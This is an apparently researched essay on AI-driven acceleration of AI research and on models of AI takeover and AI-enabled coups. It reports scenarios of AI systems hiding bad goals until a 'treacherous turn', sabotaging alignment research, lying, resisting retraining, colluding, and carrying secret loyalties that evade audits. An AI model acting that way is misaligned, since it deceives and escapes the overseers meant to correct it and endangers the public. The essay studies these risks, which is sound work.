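METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, which is consistent with a loop of this kind. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pace was measured against March 2024 to October 2025 and only on well-specified tasks. The finding also doesn't show that the faster pace would continue if Anthropic stopped buying chips.

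Most of the laboratories' own figures measure how much work AI does, not how fast research moves. Anthropic rates its research work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90 per cent of the work is at or above the level it calls "AI collaborates", where agents do large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude "leads" 26 per cent, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe AI-led work as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision.

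The rise from 1 to 26 per cent within six months is striking, but Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. People also tend to hand over the easiest work first, so the remaining 74 per cent may be much harder to hand over. Pistillo and colleagues take the rise to mean that important decisions, including safety assessments, are increasingly passing to AI. This is a stronger claim than the index supports, and they also report that humans still set the higher-level directions and decide whether to train or release a model.

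Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged as of November 2026. The number of lines each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to company figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a short change can be worth more than a long one and many experiments fail no matter how quickly they are coded.

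OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday as of November. This figure counts all the hours agents run, including those that produce nothing useful. In September, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Humans still direct the system and set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

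Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, comes closer to the question by formally defining a level of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic says it may soon meet this definition, which implies that it does not think it has yet.

### The case for an explosion after full automation

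Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less, which does not imply infinite progress. They claim that AI is on track to automate most, possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that this could set off an explosion through better software alone. An explosion would leave society less time to adapt, weaken human oversight of AI, and erode the checks that states and institutions place on one another.

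They write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold necessary for the explosion, although gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. This agrees with Cunningham and colleagues, and the two papers share several sources.

Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, the computing power a single leading developer has today could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs. The feedback loop would then work like the labour explosion that Ord describes, and it would accelerate if the return to research was above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

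The value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use would put full automation exactly on the borderline, with steady exponential growth. The tenfold forecast therefore depends on a modest difference between uncertain estimates. It also depends on nothing else slowing progress, and the sceptics' best arguments are against this second condition.

### Which bottlenecks remain

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that diminishing returns and bottlenecks make an intelligence explosion unlikely. His point about diminishing returns has strong support outside AI. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, researchers have needed far more labour to maintain the same rate of progress. The estimates by Ho and Whitfill partly answer this objection for AI, but they rest on limited data from a period when humans did the research, and Chan and colleagues stress how uncertain the estimates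 are.

A related objection is that more researchers cannot produce new insights in parallel. A thousand agents can test a thousand variations of a known method, but if the next big advance depends on one idea, most of them might repeat each other's work. Data on human researchers already includes some duplication, but it is weak evidence of what would happen when a workforce grows from thousands to millions of near-identical copies.

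The evidence from 2026 on whether AI has good research judgement is mixed. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April, against 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. An automated system has also produced a paper, from idea to write-up, that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. However, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced humans can finish in hours or days. These results make it hard to argue that AI can only carry out instructions, but they do not show whether it can find the kind of idea that starts a new line of research.

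Uneven skills could also make an acceleration short-lived. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using one unit of computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency does not quite double, and further work on the improved process can save at most another 0.01 units. Cunningham and colleagues call this brief acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where people can easily check the results, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new architectures. AI could then get very good at improving benchmark scores without becoming much more useful in most of the economy.

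Computing for experiments is probably the most serious bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. Chan and colleagues concede that the limited data would rule out a software explosion if experiments needed proportionally more computing as training runs grew. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so companies could keep speeding them up.

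That reply works only if the improvements keep coming when the supply of chips stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore have needed larger computers to have its full effect. Or researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they knew they would have more chips. Past data cannot easily distinguish these explanations, which lead to opposite forecasts for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips.

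Training time also limits the pace. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so the generation time, in Ord's sense, is long. Companies can repeatedly improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement this allows. Data is less of a problem for AI research than for fields such as biology, because AI agents can run their own tests and learn from the results. But the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

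Waiting for humans may be the easiest bottleneck to remove. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, so the same sessions would take about a fifth of the time without the waiting. As AI does more of the other work, each remaining human step causes a larger share of the delay, and the company gains more by removing it. But people spend some of that time catching mistakes. Anthropic's monitors already flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff look at about 50 of them. Removing the delay would speed up research only if AI could catch enough of the errors that people now find.

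### What AI researchers expect

Some well-informed people expect the acceleration soon. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces lectures from November 2026 in which Paul Christiano predicted much faster gains within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. This is a judgement about where the trend is going, and nobody has yet measured such a jump. Forecasters were more cautious in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple its pace by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

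For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers to explain their views. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, in which AI gets very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

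They disagreed about what would happen next, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers see the newest systems first, which is a reason to take them seriously, but they also work for firms that have bet on this outcome. The interviewers' definition of an explosion as self-sustaining "exponential growth" may also have hidden some disagreement. Exponential growth is only the borderline case in the growth equation, so two people could both expect an explosion but at very different speeds.

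We can't infer from this sample what most AI researchers think. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and ten of the participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, some of them from a training programme in AI safety. Field and colleagues also used Claude to sort participants' answers into categories. The interviews took place before nearly all of the laboratory figures from 2026, which might have changed some participants' minds in either direction.

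Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use. The reasons included competition and the shortage of chips. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries, which would make selling access to the system a poor use of the chips. If the best systems stay internal, public models will become a worse guide to the pace of research, and outsiders will depend even more on figures that companies choose to publish.

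## Sudden takeover by one AI system

In the best-known model of the transition, a single AI system ends up in control of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, developed the idea in the 2000s, and Nick Bostrom gave it its fullest statement in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument has five steps:

1. One AI system becomes much more capable than its rivals.
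2. Its lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage.
3. It has goals that it could achieve better if it controlled the world.
4. It behaves well and hides these goals for as long as people could stop it.
5. When nobody can stop it any more, it takes control.

An intelligence explosion matters most in explaining how one AI system could gain a lead over others and turn it into a decisive advantage. AI systems can develop bad goals and conceal them even if AI improves slowly, so people who reject the idea of an explosion still have reason to worry about both. An explosion would make concealment easier, because people would have less time to notice it.

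### From a lead to control

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his view on whether a single project could come to dictate the future. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to form what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. In the historical technology races he examined, the leader was usually between a few months and a few years ahead.

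Whether one laboratory's lead is decisive depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose two laboratories are six months apart. If takeoff lasts ten years, the second laboratory stays close behind the first. If it lasts three months, the first laboratory has a superintelligence before the second has begun its own takeoff. Bostrom adds that even a rival whose takeoff has begun could be too far behind to catch up when the leader finishes, because progress accelerates towards the end. The lead shrinks if ideas leak or a government confiscates the project.

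*Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, lists six "superpowers" that would help a system take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, but a system that is extremely good at AI research could give itself the others. In his scenario, researchers build a system that gradually takes over the work of improving itself, which sets off an intelligence explosion. The system then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be harmless and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that they cannot resist.

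"Treacherous turn" is Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI system with bad goals stops waiting and uses force. *Treacherous Turn* adds that a weak system also has a positive reason to cooperate, because it gains from trade. Until the turn, a patient system with bad goals would pass the same tests as a well-aligned one.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis has criticised the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size over other animals gave humans enormous power. Davis replies that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. A superintelligence might have no more control over our lives than an elephant has over a mouse's, despite the elephant's far bigger brain. This is a fair objection to assuming that power simply rises with intelligence. It applies less to a system known to be good at hacking or weapons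 design, because those abilities give power directly.

### Could one project outrun the world?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects a long exchange of blog posts, mostly from late 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began with an imaginary company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to make better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

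The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never dominated anything. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

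Hanson also argued that each great transition had given its pioneers a smaller advantage than the last. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. When farming spread through Europe, the invading farmers supplied only about 20 to 50 per cent of the later population, because the locals learned to farm. Western Europeans were about 18 per cent of the world's population in 1500, and he doubted that more than half of the people alive today descend from them. Information now leaks more easily, and people who depend on each other for trade find it harder to displace one another.

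Yudkowsky thought these comparisons missed what would be new about AI. Evolution produced cats without cats redesigning evolution, and scientists have transformed the world with much the same brains as the first farmers. In both cases, the process making the improvements has barely changed. An AI that could rewrite its own design would change that process too, he argued, so its progress would either stall or accelerate rapidly, depending on how strong the feedback was.

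Fast growth alone would not give one project control, since the whole world could share in it. Much of the debate was about whether improvements would stay with the project that made them. Hanson compared a mind to a city, whose value lies mostly in the detail it has accumulated. Nobody could outdo New York by building a better-planned city in an empty field. If minds are like this, groups that share their improvements should beat a project working alone. Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a car, which a good designer can improve as a whole. He argued that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as humans, yet four chimpanzees together do not match one human's intelligence. He also expected AI systems to have trouble exchanging what they had learned, because each would store its concepts in its own way.

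A project that buys its chips and electricity from others faces a further limit. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book, points to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a fraction f of a group's performance depends on a capability that becomes n times better, the group as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

With f = 0.9, even an infinite improvement in software makes the group only ten times faster, because the other tenth of its work takes as long as before. Yudkowsky answered that very advanced nanotechnology could let one group make everything it needed on a single site. He accepted that several countries might develop such technology in parallel, but thought their race could become unstable. If digital minds ran a thousand times faster than people, a one-day lead would give them almost three years of extra thinking.

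AI has since developed in a way that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted well. Hanson had some sympathy for Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand. Modern systems instead use a general method to learn from raw data, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. He has said that they generalised faster and earlier than he had argued. But they need vast amounts of data and computing power, and several companies have reached similar results within months of each other. This is much closer to what Hanson expected than to a small team suddenly overtaking everybody. That could change if AI takes over AI research and the laboratories keep their best systems for internal use, because improvements would then reach competitors more slowly.

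Paul Christiano made the argument about size more precise in a guest contribution to Grace's post. A small group with a technological advantage will do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage outweighs the difference in size. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

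One reader objected that a project could steal resources, or could dominate by controlling only the world's armies. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it steal theirs. The one exception he took seriously was that the ability to do AI research might suddenly become the world's most valuable resource, in which case a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. Such a surprise is less likely now that governments and investors watch the leading laboratories closely.

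In 2018 Christiano proposed a test for the gradual view. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In that case, people would see several years of obvious economic upheaval before the fastest growth. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Many services instead of one mind

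Grace notes that an extremely capable AI program might have no strategic advantage at all, because different owners could run copies of it for different purposes. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed a similar idea into a full alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes superintelligence as a large collection of services that do tasks such as translating, designing chips, testing software, and developing new services. In his model, these services together can do anything a superintelligent agent could, including AI research, so recursive self-improvement can happen without any single system improving itself.

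If superintelligence took the form of many separate services, as Drexler proposed, the takeover argument would be weaker. No single system would hold the lead, and most services would have no use for power, because each would have a limited job to finish with limited time and resources. People could also use some services to check others. Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of superintelligence without building agents with open-ended goals. He did not rule out that someone would build one, but argued that people would then have powerful services to help with defence.

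Since then, AI development has only partly followed his model. Companies sell AI as a service and mostly give it bounded tasks. But customers want systems that can work alone for long periods, and a work week would give such a system a long time to make plans. Many of the services also run on the same few general models. If one of those models had a bad goal, thousands of services would have it at once, and using one service to check another would be much less useful.

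In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually general. Safety tests on each agent could then miss an ability that only the network has. They propose placing the agents in controlled markets, with rules about identity, reputation and access to the outside world.

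A network of AI systems makes it harder for one system to take over, but many systems could still do so together. They would have to agree on a plan and keep it secret, and any of them might gain by reporting the others. It is unclear whether AI systems would be better than humans at this kind of coordination. Kokotajlo expects them to be, partly because they might be able to inspect each other's code. However, developers could train them to expose one another.

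### What changes if takeover is hard

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover relies heavily on the assumption that takeover would be easy. An AI system could rationally attempt a takeover only if it could make and follow complex plans, considered takeover as an option, and cared about results in the world over a long enough period. World domination would not help a system bring someone coffee within five minutes if domination took longer than that. Carlsmith thinks developers will probably build systems that plan and care about results, because these make good assistants, but he finds the case for very long time horizons weaker.

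The system must then prefer to try. Carlsmith lists five things that affect this, and a simple bet shows how they fit together. Let S be the value the system puts on a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, B the value of its best peaceful option, and p its chance of success. If it dislikes some of the acts involved, such as lying or killing, let I be the cost of that dislike. It will try if

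pS + (1 − p)F − I > B

Suppose S is 100, F is 0, B is 90 and I is 0. The system will then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If its developers are about to retrain it with different goals, B may be only 20, and any chance above 20 per cent will be enough. If B is 90 and I is 15, it won't try even if success is certain.

In the classic argument, the probability of a successful takeover, p, is close to 1 and the system has many routes to power. The risk of failure then hardly matters, so almost any gain over the peaceful option is enough to make takeover worthwhile for the system. Bostrom's example is a system that wants to make at least one paperclip. Its goal is modest, but if it can easily take over the world, it might as well do so to check and recheck that the paperclip exists. Having many routes also makes prohibitions less useful. A system that will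 not lie, for example, will probably find a route that avoids lying if there are enough routes.

If the system has perhaps a 40 per cent chance of success (p) and only two routes to takeover, details that the classic argument could ignore become important. Developers could lower p with better monitoring, or raise B by doing more to advance the system's goals when it cooperates. Even a crude aversion to deception might be enough to prevent an attempt if every route requires deception. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that power-seeking depends on a system's objectives and constraints, and that each step from a failure to a catastrophe needs its own evidence.

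Carlsmith accepts that AI may keep improving until takeover is easy, but he thinks the weaker systems that come first could do a great deal of useful work on alignment, security and coordination before then. His argument therefore focuses on this earlier stage, when people still have some influence over the incentives. The argument is much more helpful in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, where this stage might last only weeks.

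### AI 2027 as a worked example

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They meant it as a concrete forecast that others could check, and it contains most of the steps in the takeover argument.

The company concentrates on automating AI research. By early 2026, its AI helps it improve algorithms 50 per cent faster than human researchers could alone. In January 2027 a model called Agent-2 triples the pace, and China steals it the following month. In March the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better than any human. By September Agent-4 is also better than any human at AI research, and its copies make about a year's progress in a week.

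Agent-4 has learned to pursue success at its tasks, and it treats its developers' rules as obstacles. The researchers cannot read its internal reasoning directly, but they eventually find evidence that it has been sabotaging alignment research and intends to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. Someone leaks the story to the press. China is only a few months behind, and the scenario branches when a committee of company and government officials has to decide what to do.

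In one ending the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds Agent-5. Agent-5 earns officials' trust and gradually takes over much of the work of government, the economy and the military. It later makes a secret bargain with the leading Chinese system, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly all humans with biological weapons. In the other ending the committee isolates Agent-4, catches it lying and shuts it down. The company goes back to models whose reasoning people can read and builds an aligned superintelligence from them, which leaves a small committee with extraordinary power.

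The ending in which humans die departs from the classic model in several ways. Concealment fails, because the researchers catch Agent-4 while they can still switch it off. Their leaders keep it running because they are afraid of falling behind a rival. More than two years pass between that decision and the attack, and in that time people voluntarily hand over most of their power. Two AI systems then carry out the final seizure together. Only the research acceleration of 2027 requires an intelligence explosion. Leaders could fear a rival, and people could grow to trust a useful system, without one.

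AI 2027 initially predicted faster progress than occurred. In early 2026 its team graded the predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable ones had come true at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative ones were on schedule. If progress from April 2025 on continued at 65 per cent of that pace, the events the scenario sets in September 2027 would take place around the end of 2028. A constant slowdown is a crude correction to a scenario in which progress accelerates, and Kokotajlo has since gone back to expecting runaway acceleration in AI research in 2027. The grading is weak evidence about the later steps, because benchmark scores could rise on schedule even if Agent-4 turned out to be honest or the committee switched it off.

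### Conquest as a precedent

Christiano's calculation treats a takeover as a contest between total resources, which a newcomer can win only by growing larger than everyone else. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that real conquests often did not work this way and describes three examples from the early sixteenth century.

| Conqueror | Own soldiers | Local help | Opponents |
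|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | about 500 at first, 1,000 in the final assault | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | 80,000 to 300,000 warriors in the final assault |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 at first | some Inca generals | an empire larger than that of the Aztecs |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, from 1506 | usually about 1,000 | allies gained from local conflicts | wealthy states, some with more cannon than he had |

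Cortés and Pizarro both seized an emperor by treachery and tried to rule through him. Cortés also had to defeat a larger Spanish force that came to arrest him, and he added the survivors to his army. Afonso wanted strategic ports instead of whole empires. Kokotajlo dates Afonso's success to 1513, which is too early, since Afonso failed to take Aden that year and secured Hormuz only in 1515. But he had taken Goa in 1510 and Malacca, a powerful city-state very far from Portugal, in 1511.

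Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. An AI system might therefore be able to take over without swarms of tiny robots or irresistible powers of persuasion. He warns that he is not a historian and that his three historical cases prove nothing about AI.

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI risk, objected that disease was a large part of why the Spanish conquests succeeded. Smallpox and other Old World illnesses killed much of the population of the Americas, while the Spaniards had considerable immunity. In Peru, an epidemic killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to the civil war that he exploited. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where disease favoured the defenders, until the late nineteenth century.

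Kokotajlo replied that no plague helped Afonso, and that Cortés had already taken the emperor hostage and allied with the city of Tlaxcala before smallpox reached the Aztecs. Even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 per cent, he argued, they would still have been far stronger on paper than a few hundred Spaniards. Barnett answered that a society that has lost most of its people and leaders is much weaker than a healthy society of the same reduced size. This seems right, and it makes the 90 per cent calculation a poor guide. For a while Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he dropped that limit after reading three long histories. The timing in Mexico supports him on how Cortés got started, but it is less clear that Cortés would have won the final siege without the epidemic, which had killed the new emperor and many of the defenders.

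The claim that the technological advantage was small is harder to reconcile with historians' work. The military historian Bret Devereaux argues that armies in the Americas were thousands of years behind those of the Old World, and that any one of steel, horses, ocean-going ships or dense, disciplined formations would probably have given an invader an overwhelming advantage. He thinks a Roman legion would have had many of the same strengths if it could have crossed the Atlantic. He also describes Portuguese warships as practically unbeatable by any other ships in the Indian Ocean. The cases therefore support the conclusion that a small force can win if it has a very large advantage in a few things that matter, which is narrower than Kokotajlo's conclusion. An AI system might have such an advantage in hacking, for example, while having almost no physical resources of its own.

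The failures also deserve more attention than Kokotajlo gives them. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Like Cortés, he had steel and horses, but he had no emperor to capture and made no major alliance.

A different objection is that conquistadors arrive from outside, whereas people build AI systems and put them to work. Kokotajlo answered with a thought experiment in which European traders discover Atlantis in 1500. It is a rich island with the technology of ancient Greece, surrounded by cliffs that make invasion impossible. The Atlanteans hire Europeans and buy their goods, but their religion forbids them to learn European languages or understand European ideas. They can use guns but cannot make them. By 1800, Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy, including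 all research. Kokotajlo thinks it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge, even though every European came by invitation and began as a servant.

The religious laws represent the limits of the human brain. Historical peoples could learn from their invaders. Inca forces, for example, became better at fighting horsemen and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements during a later rebellion. If AI systems keep improving beyond what people can understand, humans could not catch up in this way. However, the story assumes that the Europeans have interests of their own and can act on them together. Developers choose how to train AI systems, which the Atlanteans could not do with their servants. Kokotajlo agrees that this is a huge advantage, but only if developers succeed at alignment or limit what AI systems can do. The story also takes 300 years, so it supports the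 claim that the weaker side eventually loses control better than the claim that it loses control suddenly.

The main lesson of the three conquests is that allies matter. Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attribute much of the Spanish success to divisions among the local peoples rather than to a handful of Spaniards. Most of the warriors who besieged the Aztec capital were from Mexico, resented Aztec rule and had good reasons to accept Spanish help. Spain later broke its treaties with them. An AI takeover could begin in a similar way, with one side in a war or a commercial rivalry taking advice from a system that helps it win. Anyone who counted only the system's own computers and money would then badly underestimate its strength.

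Dependence on allies is also a weakness. In July 1520 Cortés fled the Aztec capital with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans could have destroyed his remaining force, but they still wanted his help against the Aztecs.

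## Seizure of power by a small group of people using AI

Coup leaders depend on allies who could destroy them. Some writers fear that AI will remove this dependence. In their model of the transition, AI systems follow orders, and the danger comes from the people who give them. In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest account of how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state. They think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try, and that established democracies are also at risk.

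The model assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Several versions also require robots that can replace soldiers, but none requires AI systems to have aims of their own.

### Why coups need people

Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry one out, provided they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. But soldiers can refuse to take part, and in mature democracies they nearly always would. They are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so an officer who joined a coup would expect to lose.

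The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed largely because of such refusals. The plotters included the vice president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. They detained President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied them from the parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect it. Officers of Alpha, a KGB special forces unit, refused to storm the building, and some army units went over to Yeltsin. On the third day the defence minister withdrew the troops. The plotters' indecision also contributed to the coup's failure.

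If the plotters had controlled autonomous weapons, Alpha's refusal would not have mattered. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could also weaken resistance after a coup, because strikes achieve little if machines can do the strikers' work. The new ruler could also replace the people who had helped him, so he would no longer have to keep them happy.

### How AI could replace cooperation

Davidson and colleagues describe three mechanisms: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

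An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or a small group, whatever the law or the institution requires. A head of state can seek this openly. He is often the formal head of the military, so he has a respectable reason to ask for weapons that follow his orders, and in a war few people might object. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves human operators to judge whether an order is legal. If AI replaced the operators too, it would have to make that judgement itself, and many officials would understandably hesitate to let a weapon refuse a general's order. Singular loyalty could also be dangerous in civilian government. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, and a leader with cheap, obedient AI labour could enforce the law selectively against opponents.

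An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users or an institution while covertly advancing the interests of another person or organisation, known as the principal. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely principal is an executive at a leading AI developer. Once AI does the research, an executive could have a secret loyalty built in without involving any employees. Laboratories are already moving in this direction. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at Anthropic review about 0.0001 per cent or less of what its agents do. Employees would therefore have less chance of noticing wrongdoing, though the estimate is not evidence that any has occurred.

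Exclusive access means that a few people control AI far more capable than anyone else's. Davidson and colleagues cite a projection that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing as efficiently as the brain does, whoever controlled the company's AI could have between one million and ten billion human-level experts working day and night.

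Exclusive access could help with a coup even if the army still consisted of people. In one of the report's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few senior officers hack it to send everyone a message at once that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. Soldiers who would have refused if they had expected others to refuse now think resistance is pointless.

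### From a research lead to control of a state

The report's most complete scenario combines all three mechanisms. In 2030 the American government puts its leading AI development into one laboratory, Project Prometheus, under a fictional director called Nathan Reeves. The laboratory pulls far ahead of every competitor. A private company with a similar lead could follow much the same path.

Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. This is probably the easiest time to stop him, because employees can still object, resign or talk to the press. Davidson and colleagues recommend that separate human teams keep control of different stages of development even when AI could do all the work, and that large computing projects require approval from several people.

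As superintelligence approaches, Reeves begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He may not have planned a coup before then. The plan would fail if his AI systems refused to plant hidden loyalties, or if someone outside his control read the logs of his requests to them.

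Each generation of AI then passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside testers miss it because their technology is far behind. They would be more likely to detect it if they could examine the models' training data, code and internal workings. But they would need AI tools from another developer, since Reeves's systems could sabotage the audit.

The military buys drones, tanks and communication networks that are all secretly loyal to Reeves. If it bought from several suppliers, he might control too few machines for a coup, unless those suppliers all used his AI to design their products.

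When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Requiring several officers to approve each order would not help at this point, because the robots have only been pretending to follow such rules. A remote off-switch that works independently of the AI might still stop them.

Reeves succeeds only because each of these safeguards is missing or fails. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, so the scenario shows how a coup could happen but not how likely one is.

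### Rivals, courts and factories

The most obvious objection is that rival laboratories would keep one another in check. Davidson and colleagues reply that there may soon be fewer laboratories, because costs are rising, governments may merge them, and the first company to automate AI research could pull away from the others. That company could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. So far the evidence favours the objection, since several companies have stayed within months of each other. Their reply is a forecast that depends heavily on the feedback loop in AI research becoming much stronger.

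Rival states are a weaker check. They could limit what a new dictator did abroad, unless his country had a decisive strategic advantage, but they would have trouble reversing a coup inside a major power. Fear of rivals could even make a coup easier, because it is a common reason for rushing military AI into service.

Courts could declare a seizure of power illegal, but they depend on other people to enforce their rulings. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and suggest that a court might have a veto over orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. This would be difficult in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities may disagree about what the law is. Systems that always deferred to a supreme court would let its judges stage a coup, whereas an army today would probably ignore judges who suddenly claimed to run the government.

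A further objection is that even a brilliant plan needs chips, materials and factories. This objection is strongest against the scenario in which a company builds its own army. The company automates its workforce, earns and raises trillions of dollars, and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the robots start making tiny armed drones. The last step could be secret and quick, but the government would see the factories long before that. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that inspectors look at what a factory could make, whatever its owner says it is for. The objection has little force against someone who hacks or secretly controls robots that the army already owns, because that person doesn't need to build factories that taxpayers have already funded.

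### Whether a loyalty would stay hidden

Davidson and colleagues concede that secretly building a hidden loyalty into a prominent system would have been very difficult with the AI of 2025. They expect this to change as AI takes over AI research and the leading developer's technology becomes more advanced than its auditors' technology.

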